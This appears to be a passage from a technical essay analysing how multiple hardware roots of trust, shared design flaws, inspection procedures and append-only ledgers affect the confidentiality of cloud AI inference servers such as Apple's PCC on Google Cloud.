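The nested evidence stops a hostile host that has no Intel key, but not the attacker in TEE.fail. More hashing cannot fix this, because the guest computes the hash and holds one end of the encrypted connection, and Intel's quote is the only evidence in this exchange that the guest is genuine. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential virtual machines, accordingly describes the CPU as the "attestation trust anchor" when a machine has a confidential GPU. An attacker who can forge Intel quotes can put any GPU's report into the report data, and the hash will match. To stop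 that attacker, the verifier would need evidence from outside the guest about which GPU sits in which server, for example from the platform chip or from a record made when someone inspected the machine.

A fresh nonce also does not prove that the platform chip answering is the one in the server being checked. The operator could pass the nonce to a Titan chip in a different, healthy server and relay its answer.

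Verifiers also need a standard way to report whether they have checked these links. The draft by Kostal and colleagues defines a common format for verdicts on Azure machines that combine TDX with NVIDIA GPUs. Its approach is "all-or-nothing": the relying party should release secrets only if the verifier trusts every component and has established that they belong together. An optional field in the verdict records whether they belong together as true, false or unknown. A relying party that wants this protection therefore has to require the field.

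The draft also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check and that GPUs do not share secrets over direct connections such as NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link between GPUs. Models too large for one GPU normally need such connections. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt them, but the draft does not cover encrypted connections.

### The acceptance rule

Suppose the verifier has solved the binding problem. Let c be a component (a piece of software or firmware on the server), and let R(c) be the set of roots that must attest to it. The verifier accepts c only if every root in R(c) reports an approved measurement of c.

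Now let S be the set of vendors whose roots the attacker controls, whether by stealing keys, exploiting flaws or compelling the companies to cooperate. If R(c) contains even one root outside S, that root reports the true measurement and the verifier rejects the component. The attacker can therefore falsify c only if

R(c) ⊆ S

that is, only if the attacker controls every root that must vouch for c. An attacker who wants a user's prompt needs this to be true of just one component that could leak it. Resisting any single vendor therefore takes at least two roots for every such component, and resisting any k vendors working together takes k + 1. Adding a third root for the guest does nothing for a server whose GPU firmware has only one.

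The rule also covers components that no chip measures, such as the altered memory modules in the previous section. For these, R(c) is empty and therefore contained in every S, so the attacker does not need to control any vendor.

Apple did not publish which roots it assigns to which components in the June announcement. The assignment below is invented to illustrate the rule, and assumes that each chip can obtain the evidence it must provide.

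| Component | Could leak a prompt? | Intel | NVIDIA | Google | Vendors the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest software | Yes | Required | – | Required | Intel and Google |
| GPU firmware | Yes | – | Required | Required | NVIDIA and Google |
| Host firmware and hypervisor | Yes | Required | – | Required | Intel and Google |
| Network card firmware | No, it handles only encrypted prompts | – | – | Required | Google |

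An attacker who controls Intel, NVIDIA, or both cannot falsify anything in this table, because falsifying any row requires control of Google. An attacker who controls only Google could falsify the network card's firmware, but the card never handles a readable prompt. The server therefore resists an attacker who controls any single vendor.

That last result is less useful because Google is also the operator. An attacker inside Google who can misuse Titan's evidence needs to compromise only one more company, either Intel or NVIDIA. For users who mainly fear the operator, the table includes only one independent vendor per component, which is no more than ordinary TDX already provides for the guest. The improvement is larger against someone who has stolen an Intel key and has no influence over Google.

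The second column also needs care, because someone has to decide which components could leak user data. If the network card in this example could read unencrypted prompts, Google alone would be enough to leak them. Every attestation would still pass, so none would reveal the mistake.

Requiring every root also makes the server less reliable. If each of two roots wrongly rejects a healthy machine with a small probability f, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is

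1 − (1 − f)² ≈ 2f

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for this kind of hardware, warns that one bad attestation signal can lead an operator to wrongly reject equipment worth millions, and that large AI machines have almost no spare parts. Accepting a component when either of two roots approves it would fix this reliability problem, but it would be less secure than relying on the stronger vendor alone, because an attacker could target the weaker one.

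### Why counting vendors can mislead

The list of suppliers in PCC on Google Cloud does not show whether the acceptance rule holds. If Intel alone vouched for the guest, NVIDIA alone for the GPU and Google alone for the host, the verifier would check three independent roots, but an attacker would need to control only one of them.

Google Cloud already offers such an arrangement on AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Google Cloud, AMD's security processor measures the virtual machine's firmware before it starts, and a virtual security chip managed by Google's hypervisor holds the measurements of the bootloader, kernel and later software. A customer can collect signatures that trace back to both AMD and Google. But the required evidence for the kernel comes only from Google, so R(kernel) = {Google}.

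Even two signatures on the same component may not be independent, because a chip can sign a measurement that other software gave it. Google's TDX machines still include the virtual security chip for programs that expect one, and the guest's firmware gives the chip its measurements. A verifier that counted the chip as a second root beside Intel would have two signatures on the guest's kernel. But if Intel's quote is the only evidence of which firmware is running, the second signature adds no protection against a compromise of Intel. An attacker who can forge that quote can run firmware that reports the approved hashes, and the virtual chip will sign them even though Google has done nothing wrong.

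A root counts towards R(c) only if its measurement of c would still be correct when the other roots have failed. Evidence may pass through another vendor's software if the measuring chip has already signed it, because the software can then withhold the evidence but not rewrite it. NVIDIA's report meets this test for the GPU's firmware, since the guest only carries the report, but not for the claim that this GPU is attached to this guest, which comes from the guest itself.

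### The confidential TPU and its AMD host

Google's newest confidential system, TPU 8tx, combines chips from Google and AMD, but it is not clear that the two companies vouch for the same software. Google announced the system, a version of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) AI accelerator, on 9 November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, it uses the same silicon as the existing TPU 8t but has AMD EPYC host processors instead of Google's Arm-based Axion. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as a system for "secure and confidential inference" and lists it as coming soon.

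AMD says that the system verifies an accelerator's identity and security configuration before letting it access protected memory directly. Prompts and model weights stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and on their way to the accelerator, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU processes them. By this account, AMD's root of trust attests to the confidential virtual machine, and Google's presumably attests to the TPU. Unless AMD's hardware can also measure the TPU's firmware independently, Google alone could falsify the TPU's attestation.

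Google has not explained why it chose AMD. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google's audited confidential computing software currently runs only on AMD and Intel machines, and notes that the AMD processor's connections match the TPU's. Neither reason concerns a second root of trust. Chuang and colleagues also used a memory tap to recover keys from a confidential virtual machine on the same generation of AMD processor.

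Trusted Computing Group argues that collusion is less likely when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, and that this becomes more complicated as cloud providers make their own chips. In Google's data centres, NVIDIA GPUs keep that separation, but Google's own TPUs do not. TechRadar reports that Google plans to let selected customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centres, where Google would be the chip vendor but not the operator. Google has not yet published the key security details, so it is too early to tell whether the system could satisfy a two-root rule.

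### Who combines the evidence

*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, a May 2026 draft in the Internet Engineering Task Force by Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, describes how several verifiers can share the work of checking evidence from different vendors. They think one verifier is unlikely to always have the approved measurements and expertise for every part of a changing machine. Some vendors may also prefer not to reveal their reference values to a central verifier.

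In the hierarchical arrangement, a lead verifier receives all the evidence, sends each part to a specialist verifier, such as NVIDIA's service for the GPU, and combines the results into one verdict. In the cascaded arrangement, the evidence moves from one verifier to the next. Each checks what it can and adds its result, and the combined verdict travels back along the chain. A system can also mix the two arrangements, for instance when a verifier in the chain leads its own group.

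Deshpande and colleagues identify the lead verifier as a single point of failure, because a compromised one could approve a malicious machine regardless of the specialist verifiers' results. They recommend protecting its keys and making its work auditable. In the cascaded arrangement, any compromised verifier can insert false results. The lead verifier, or the first verifier in a cascade, must also check that the evidence is fresh.

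The draft addresses a different problem from multi-root attestation. It assumes that the keys that sign the evidence are safe, while the two-root rule exists because one vendor's keys may not be. Splitting the checking among specialists also leaves each component with a single root unless the policy requires more. A relying party that accepts one combined verdict must trust the verifier that signed it, so independent roots protect the relying party only if that verifier is honest. The relying party could avoid this dependence by checking the original signatures itself or by requiring matching verdicts from verifiers run by different companies.

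According to Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, Google began in June 2026 to let customers of Confidential Space, its service for computing on data from several parties, have Intel's Trust Authority, rather than Google, check the evidence before their keys are released. Where the evidence is an Intel quote, however, Intel both certifies the chip and judges the result, so the check still depends on one chip maker.

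### What confidential mode costs

If the protection made inference much slower, few providers would adopt it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload once with confidential computing on and once with it off. Both work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting a low figure, but they explain in detail what causes the slowdown.

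| Workload | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference with a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference with unfavourable software settings or workloads | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Much of the difference comes from how often the CPU gives the GPU new work. The calculations on the GPU barely slowed down, but each instruction to start one passes through an encrypted channel, which increased the time per instruction from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds in the test. A simulated model needed about 181 of these instructions for each step of text generation. Confidential mode made the step take 2.41 times as long when the software sent them one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded the whole sequence and submitted it at once.

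The overhead on traffic between GPUs is harder to reduce. The hardware takes a roughly constant time to encrypt each byte, so workloads that exchange more data lose more time. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training overhead to this encryption. They recommend using no more GPUs than a model needs, and found that four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight for the model in the table.

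These figures exclude the time for attestation and for starting the virtual machine. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests on an older H100 GPU, producing the TDX quote and the GPU's evidence took about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds. A second on every prompt would be noticeable, but a server can attest a public key once, outside the request path, and use it for many prompts. Neither group measured a third signature from a platform chip. Speed therefore seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to a two-root rule. Finding a second chip that can measure each component is probably harder.

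### Malicious silicon

The acceptance rule protects against false statements about software, but not against a processor that reports its software accurately and still steals the data.

Suppose someone at Intel, or at a factory that makes its chips, added a hidden circuit that copies parts of a prompt to unprotected memory. The guest, the host's firmware and the microcode would all be the approved versions, so Intel's quote and Titan's evidence about the machine would both be accurate. A second vendor's chip can confirm which firmware a processor loaded, but it can't measure the processor's transistors.

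A GPU presents the same problem. Gu and colleagues note that code and data must be in the GPU's memory as plaintext before it can process them. Malicious logic in the GPU could read them there, no matter how many companies had vouched for its firmware. A two-root rule therefore helps against someone who steals NVIDIA's attestation keys, but not against someone who can alter its chip designs.

Malicious firmware can cause a similar failure if the vendor distributes it as an ordinary release. Both roots would correctly report its hash, and the hash would be on the approved list. Someone has to examine the firmware before approving it, but Gu and colleagues found that most of NVIDIA's confidential computing code is closed, which makes this difficult.

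Signal, the private messaging service, limits this risk for a much simpler task. Its Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3) lets users who have lost their phones recover an encryption key by entering a PIN. SVR3 distributes the key across TEEs based on Intel, AMD and Amazon technology, in three companies' clouds, so that no vendor's hardware holds all of it.

The simplest scheme of this kind takes a secret s and two random strings of the same length, a and b. It then computes a third string, with ⊕ for combining two strings bit by bit so that equal bits give 0 and different bits give 1:

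c = s ⊕ a ⊕ b

Combining all three strings recovers s, while any two reveal nothing about it. SVR3 needs a more elaborate protocol, partly because it must limit the number of PIN guesses, but it has the same basic advantage that a malicious processor from one vendor can access only its own share. In multi-root attestation, by contrast, two vendors vouch for the software, but one vendor's processor may still handle the whole secret.

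Signal's servers have to store a short secret and help the user recover it. A language model has to perform a very large calculation on the prompt, and only some of that calculation is easy to split. Suppose that two chips hold numbers a and b that add up to a secret value x. For multiplication by a known weight W, each chip can work on its own share, because

W(a + b) = Wa + Wb

But between these multiplications, a model applies functions that do not split this way. One common function replaces negative numbers with zero. If a = 3 and b = −5, then x = −2 and the correct result is 0. Applying the function to each share separately gives 3 and 0, which add to 3. The part of a language model that relates words to one another also multiplies values derived from the prompt together, and neither chip can do that with its share alone.

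Secure multi-party computation protocols can handle such steps, but they require the chips to exchange data repeatedly, in every layer of the model and for every new word or word fragment. Asad and Grunseid found that traffic between GPUs was already a major source of overhead inside one server, where the links are very fast. Chips in separate clouds would have to communicate over far slower connections and also do the extra arithmetic that the protocols require.

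Faster ways of using two vendors' chips give up most of the protection. A provider could run the first half of the model's layers on one vendor's chips and the second half on another's, but the first vendor's chips would receive the whole prompt, and the second vendor's chips would receive intermediate values that may still reveal much of it. Running the full model on both vendors' chips and comparing the answers could expose tampering with the output, but both sets of chips would receive the prompt. A service that needs to answer within seconds therefore still has to trust the processors that handle the unencrypted prompt. In PCC on Google Cloud, these are Intel's CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs.

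## When separate roots of trust fail together

The vendors behind Apple's two-root rule are independent companies, as Apple says, but their chips may still fail together. A second root adds little protection if whatever compromises the first usually compromises the second.

### What a common cause does to the odds

Suppose an attacker has a probability p = 0.01 of compromising each of two roots over some period. If the failures are independent, the probability of both is

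p² = 0.0001

Now suppose that a share b = 0.1 of each root's failures has a cause that affects both roots at once, such as a flaw in a design they have in common. The other failures remain independent. The probability of losing both roots becomes

bp + ((1 − b)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108

which is nearly eleven times higher. These inputs are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either number for attestation hardware.

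Over 90% of the new total comes from the common cause. Better chips also reduce that part less. If every vendor cut p by a factor of ten, the risk would fall a hundredfold under independence but only about tenfold with b = 0.1. Halving b would reduce the risk almost as much as halving p.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. A risk-assessment handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes it as useful when data on common causes are scarce, as they are here. The handbook also warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. It generally treats a plant's emergency diesel generators as one group even when different companies built them, partly because they stand in similar surroundings and get similar maintenance. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which had similar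 seals.

Unlike pumps, these chips face deliberate attacks. An attacker who can choose which flaw to look for will prefer one that works on both chips, so b is probably higher for attacks than for accidents.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The classic test of assumed independence comes from N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Its advocates expected large gains in reliability because they assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

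Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Working from the same specification and without discussing it with the others, each student wrote a program to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was included in the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

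Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the same individual failure rates would have produced fewer than 130 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics, not to the specification. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

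Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students disputed the result. They objected that the experiment was a casual classroom exercise with a small program, too little testing and no proper development rules, and pointed to their own study of six versions, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990, that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had not tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test for it, using 20 versions, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that study also rejected independence.

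Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument, but their result is easy to overstate. Voting among three versions still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied.

For attestation, the experiment suggests that engineers at two chip makers can make the same mistake without copying each other, but it cannot provide a value for b. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence when failure rates are extremely low. Attestation is even harder to study because there are only a handful of vendors to observe.

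### Designs and code in common

Competing chip makers face similar constraints and may choose the same weak design. Intel and AMD both chose deterministic memory encryption, so requiring a root of trust from each would have added little protection against a tap on the memory bus.

Chip vendors also share ideas about what to defend against. In *Innovate privately on trusted technologies and weep*, a Google engineer who blogs as deeglaze recalls that for many months the Linux project would not accept certain fixes for confidential virtual machines because nobody had agreed on a threat model. An engineer at Intel and another then at AMD eventually wrote a single threat model for several vendors' technologies. Deeglaze reasonably welcomes this, since it allowed work on the fixes to proceed. But if those two engineers overlooked a threat, Linux may lack a defence against it on both companies'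 chips.

When two roots of trust rely on the same protocol, a flaw in it can defeat both without compromising either. In July 2026 SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarised research on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects web traffic. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp; the summary does not mention PCC. Adding a second vendor's signature would not obviously help, because the attack uses genuine evidence.

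The clearest case of a shared root is Caliptra, an open-source hardware block that chip makers can build into their processors to measure firmware and sign the results. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from the project's host, the founders are AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, who settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Intel is not a founder. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes Caliptra as a root for processors, GPUs and TPUs, while the separate Titan chips draw on another open-source project, OpenTitan. It is unclear which chips in PCC on Google Cloud, if any, contain Caliptra.

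A flaw published in August 2026 illustrates the risk. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry, describes how Caliptra's read-only code could check a firmware image and then load it from memory that an attacker could change in between. The altered firmware would run while attestation still reported the approved version's hash. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity because the attacker must already have compromised other firmware with access to that memory. But an attacker with that access could use the same method on any vendor's chip that contained the same code.

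Sharing also has an advantage. When NCC Group, a security company, audited Caliptra in 2023, it found 26 vulnerabilities, which the project addressed before the report came out. Some of them might have stayed in a private design for years. In the model, sharing raises b but may lower p. If b rose from 0.1 to 0.5, p would have to fall to roughly a fifth of its old value to keep the risk of losing both roots about the same. A heavily audited design could conceivably improve that much, but nobody has shown it.

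The software around the chips can also be shared. Much of the firmware that cloud companies put into virtual machines derives from one open-source project, EDK2, according to deeglaze. A second root does not protect against an EDK2 bug in approved firmware. The verifier is another likely common cause of failure, since one program usually checks every vendor's signatures. A mistake in that program could make it accept forged evidence for all of them.

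Two separately written verifiers would reduce that risk. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have cut the cost of writing programs enough that people are experimenting with many versions again. Two versions from the same model might well contain the same mistakes, though, as the students' programs did.

### Factories, operators and governments

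Chip makers also depend on many of the same kinds of supplier. They license ready-made circuit blocks, use outside design software and often contract out manufacture (Levine, 2020, *The Die is Cast*). One semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, and a leading licensor's blocks can end up in tens of billions of chips a year. An attacker could insert a malicious circuit at any of these stages. Levine notes that no test can prove a chip is free of tampering. The most thorough inspection requires taking the chip apart, and buyers of a licensed block have no trusted copy to compare it with.

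This evidence concerns the industry in general, and it is unclear how many suppliers Intel, NVIDIA and Google share. Intel has its own factories and NVIDIA does not, so a single compromised foundry is somewhat less of a worry for that pair. But an attacker at a foundry who alters the processor that handles the prompt doesn't need to defeat either root.

Physical access is a more concrete common cause of failure. The Intel, NVIDIA and Titan hardware that Patil and Lagar-Cavilla describe all sits on Google's platform, so one technician could reach every chip in a server during a single repair. The threats Google Cloud lists include insiders who might freeze a memory module and carry it off, attach a debugging tool to the motherboard, or install persistent malicious firmware. Its countermeasures include motherboards without debug ports, sensors that detect tampering with connectors, and a requirement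 that several people approve administrative actions.

These measures should make an attack by a lone employee much harder. They offer less to a user who distrusts Google as a company, because Google designs and runs them. The blogger deeglaze argues that a host has no business reason to attack its customers unless someone compels it. This is plausible, but the protection then comes from Google's incentives as well as the separate chips.

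A government could compel vendors to misuse their attestation keys. Intel, NVIDIA, Google and Apple are all headquartered in California, so the United States has jurisdiction over every vendor in the scheme. Such compulsion remains speculative, and orders to two companies would be harder to keep secret than an order to one. But if US law allowed such an order, it would presumably allow one to each vendor, and b for this threat could be close to 1. A second American root therefore adds little for a foreign user worried about this threat. According to SC Media UK, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those questioning whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty, because customers still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

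### The price of requiring agreement

Engineers have long used two-of-two rules where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, in which two programs run on different microprocessors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much for too long. The crew can still land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

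An inference service can stop safely because a refused prompt cannot leak, but its users then get no answers. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, treat attestation as a game that the adversary wins if the verifier approves a corrupted system. They note that a verifier that never approves anything always wins. Requiring a second root makes a service slightly more like that verifier, since it roughly doubles the rate of wrong rejections.

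Requiring several roots also slows updates. The verifier cannot accept a new release until it has approved measurements for every required root, so it has to wait for the slowest vendor. Suppose one vendor is ready after two days and the other after twenty. For eighteen days the operator has to keep running the old software, take machines out of service or temporarily accept a single root. If the release fixes a security flaw, all three options are unattractive. Thomas and colleagues add that evidence that combines a whole system into one opaque value becomes unmanageable when components change one at a time, so separate measurements for each component would help.

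Finally, every required vendor can halt the service, deliberately or by accident, by revoking certificates, delaying a firmware signature or shipping a root of trust that crashes. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7328* describes a Caliptra flaw that can make the root of trust unavailable without exposing its secrets. A service that needs Intel, NVIDIA and Google for different components stops if any one of them fails across the fleet.

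### Two of two or two of three

One remedy is to have three roots measure each component and accept it when any two agree. Without common causes, an attacker then succeeds with probability

3p² − 2p³

which is about three times the figure for two of two, because there are three pairs to choose from. In the table, each root also wrongly rejects a healthy machine, or fails to answer, with probability 0.01. The columns with a common cause assume that a tenth of each kind of failure affects all the roots at once.

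| Rule | Bad machine accepted, independent failures | Bad machine accepted, with common cause | Healthy machine rejected, independent failures | Healthy machine rejected, with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One root | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 0.0199 | 0.0189 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.00124 | 0.0003 | 0.00124 |

When roots can fail from a common cause, requiring two of three to agree is only about 15% worse at keeping bad machines out than requiring two of two, and it rejects healthy machines about fifteen times less often. No single vendor can halt the service, and the operator can drop a compromised root and continue with the other two. On these numbers, two of three looks like the better rule for a large fleet. The operator would still have to investigate every disagreement, since the outvoted root may be the only correct one.

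The comparison assumes three equally good roots. If the third is ten times easier to compromise (p = 0.1) and the roots fail independently, the chance that an attacker controls at least two rises to about 0.0021, roughly 21 times the chance of compromising both strong roots. Adding a weak third root and accepting any two is therefore less secure than requiring both strong ones.

It may also be hard to find a third chip that can measure the same component. DigiCert (2026), a certificate company, is one candidate for a third root. It announced in June that it would act as a "neutral third-party root of trust" for Google Cloud, but did not say which hardware takes the measurements it will certify. If the measurements come from Intel's processor, DigiCert would not count as a separate root.

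## Inspecting machines and recording them in an append-only ledger

Independent roots of trust do not help against an interposer under a memory module, so inspectors have to check each machine before it receives its first prompt. A hardware ledger can only preserve the result of that inspection. If the inspectors miss tampering, the ledger will list a compromised machine as good.

### How Apple admits its own servers

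Apple's inspection of the PCC servers built around its own chips starts in the factory. Apple wrote in 2024 that it inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Such images should reveal an interposer or an extra chip on the motherboard, but almost certainly not a few altered transistors inside a processor.

When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again against data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. A server that passes receives a certificate for keys derived from a unique secret in its Secure Enclave. Users' devices send data only to servers with a valid certificate, so whoever controls the certificates decides which servers can receive that data.

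Apple issues the certificates in batches, at what it calls provisioning ceremonies. One ceremony can cover thousands of servers. An audit report of June 2026 by the accounting firm EY includes Apple's description of the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Staff from three separate Apple teams take part. Without all three, Apple cannot issue certificates.
2. They confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit, a program that automates most of the work.
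3. The toolkit runs five validation checks on every server. A server that fails one of them gets no certificate.
4. For the servers that pass, the staff submit signing requests to a certification authority that Apple keeps offline.
5. The authority signs the certificates inside hardware security modules, devices that use a signing key without releasing it.

During provisioning, the toolkit also collects each server's software measurements and compares them with the approved values in Apple's public log of PCC releases. Under Apple's written requirements, the processor must also be authentic, untampered Apple silicon, the configuration must follow Apple's published policies, and Apple must maintain a chain of custody for the server's entire life, recording who held the hardware and when.

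The toolkit also confirms that the security modules have not issued any certificates outside a ceremony. Without this check, the people who run the ceremonies, or anyone else with access to the modules, could certify an extra server that no team had examined. One way to check would be to compare a signature counter inside each module with the ceremony records.

The three teams are not fully independent, because they all rely on the same toolkit. If a bug or an attacker made the toolkit report a tampered server as sound, all three would probably approve the server. Apple partly addresses this by letting the toolkit print the addresses it queries for a single check and the full responses for a single server, so that a person can repeat the check by hand. Repeating the check catches a faulty toolkit, if somebody does it, but not a faulty database behind those addresses.

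### What the auditor concluded

EY concluded that Apple's controls over this process were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, giving "reasonable assurance" that Apple had met its own commitments on security, processing integrity and confidentiality. Apple publishes a new report every quarter, covering the preceding twelve months. The earliest one listed (Apple, 2025), for the year to July 2025, already describes the five checks and the three-team rule.

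An audit of this kind shows that a company followed its procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure would expose a skilled attacker's implant. EY lists several threats that such controls may not prevent or detect, including design flaws introduced by a component's manufacturer, failures at a vendor, and persistent attackers with advanced technical means. EY gave no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity programme or its AI services, and did not examine physical security at the colocation sites Apple rents.

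Most people are not allowed to rely on the report. Companies normally use a SOC 3 report, the short form of this type of audit, to reassure the general public, but EY intends this one only for Apple, members of Apple's Security Research Device Program and Apple's enterprise customers. Apple offers it for download on its support site. Anyone outside these groups who wants to read it, including an ordinary PCC user, must first accept a notice in which they agree not to rely on it, to give up claims against EY, and not to disclose its contents or refer to EY in public.

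None of these documents describes the Google machines. The audit covered a system whose trusted computing base is an Apple chip and its software, and the audited period ended more than five weeks before Apple announced the extension to Google Cloud. Apple has not said whether anyone images Google's servers before sealing them, or whether the servers go through a similar ceremony. Google would presumably have to do much of this work itself or let Apple into its supply chain.

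If Apple can examine only some of those machines closely, the number of altered servers matters a great deal. Suppose a fraction q of a large fleet contains an implant that a close inspection would find. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n servers is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an attacker has altered 5% of the fleet, inspecting a sample of 100 servers has a 99.4% chance of finding the attack. If the attacker has altered only one server out of 10,000, the chance falls to 1%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting broad attacks than narrow ones. Some sampling is unavoidable because the most thorough way to examine a chip destroys it.

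### A parts list signed by the manufacturer

Buyers of ordinary servers have a cheaper tool, the platform certificate. This is a list of a machine's components, usually with makes, models and serial numbers, signed by the manufacturer. The manufacturer ties the list to one machine through its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and measurements. The certificate refers to the TPM's endorsement key, which the TPM's maker certifies.

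The buyer first checks the manufacturer's signature. To find out whether the certificate belongs to the delivered machine, the buyer encrypts a random number with the public endorsement key, and only the right TPM can decrypt it. Software then reads the identities of the installed components and compares them with the list.

Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) built a working prototype of such a system and described it in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (NIST Special Publication 1800-34). Their partners included Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Seagate and the National Security Agency. The team started with laptops and then extended the design to servers, where they added a monitoring system to detect component swaps and firmware changes after delivery. Buyers can repeat the comparison while a machine is in use, not just on the day it arrives.

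In December 2022, Diamond and colleagues wrote that organisations could not readily tell trustworthy products from others, that some of the tools in the guide were proofs of concept, and that adopters should expect gaps. Some of the hardware makers have since published fuller identity schemes. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes how the company provisions its switch trays, the units that connect GPUs in a rack. The chain of certificates runs from NVIDIA's root, through an intermediate certificate at headquarters, to a separate certificate for each manufacturing facility. The facility's certificate certifies the key that signs a tray's attestations. If someone stole one factory's signing key, NVIDIA could in principle revoke that factory's certificate and leave the others in place.

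A specification from the Open Compute Project (2020), a group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, covers attestation of a server's components. The server can use a component's evidence to decide whether to admit, restrict or exclude it.

A parts list is only as reliable as the identities the parts report. A GPU with a secret key can prove its identity by signing a challenge, but a memory module reports a serial number from a small rewritable chip, so a replacement can report the same number. An interposer has no identity and doesn't appear on any parts list. For memory modules and interposers, Apple's factory images are a better defence than a platform certificate.

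### Building a ledger as a hash tree

A spreadsheet of inspected machines would be enough if everybody trusted the person keeping it. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in its cloud, protects its files with hashes but still requires customers to trust Amazon. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, points out that the operator can't be assumed trustworthy when it is a party to the dispute. Apple keeps the PCC ledger and would be a party to most disputes about it.

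The usual solution is a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define one for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. A ledger with four admitted machines would work as follows. The keeper first hashes each record:

L₁ = hash( 0 ∥ record 1 ), and likewise L₂, L₃ and L₄

Then the keeper hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains:

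N₁₂ = hash( 1 ∥ L₁ ∥ L₂ )
N₃₄ = hash( 1 ∥ L₃ ∥ L₄ )
R₄ = hash( 1 ∥ N₁₂ ∥ N₃₄ )

The leading 0 or 1 distinguishes records from pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as a machine's record. The keeper signs the root together with the number of entries. Changing one character in any record changes the root.

An inclusion proof is a short list of hashes showing that an entry is in the log. To prove that record 3 is in this ledger, the keeper supplies the record, L₄ and N₁₂. The reader computes L₃ from the record, combines it with L₄ to get N₃₄, combines N₁₂ with N₃₄, and compares the result with the signed root. To forge a proof for an unlisted machine, an attacker would have to find hashes that lead from a false record to the same root, which nobody knows how to do.

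Doubling the ledger adds one hash to the proof. A ledger with 65,536 (2¹⁶) entries needs 16 hashes, or 512 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. A phone could check this proof almost instantly without downloading the ledger. *Right to History* (2026), another proposal for recording what AI agents do, cites a result by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

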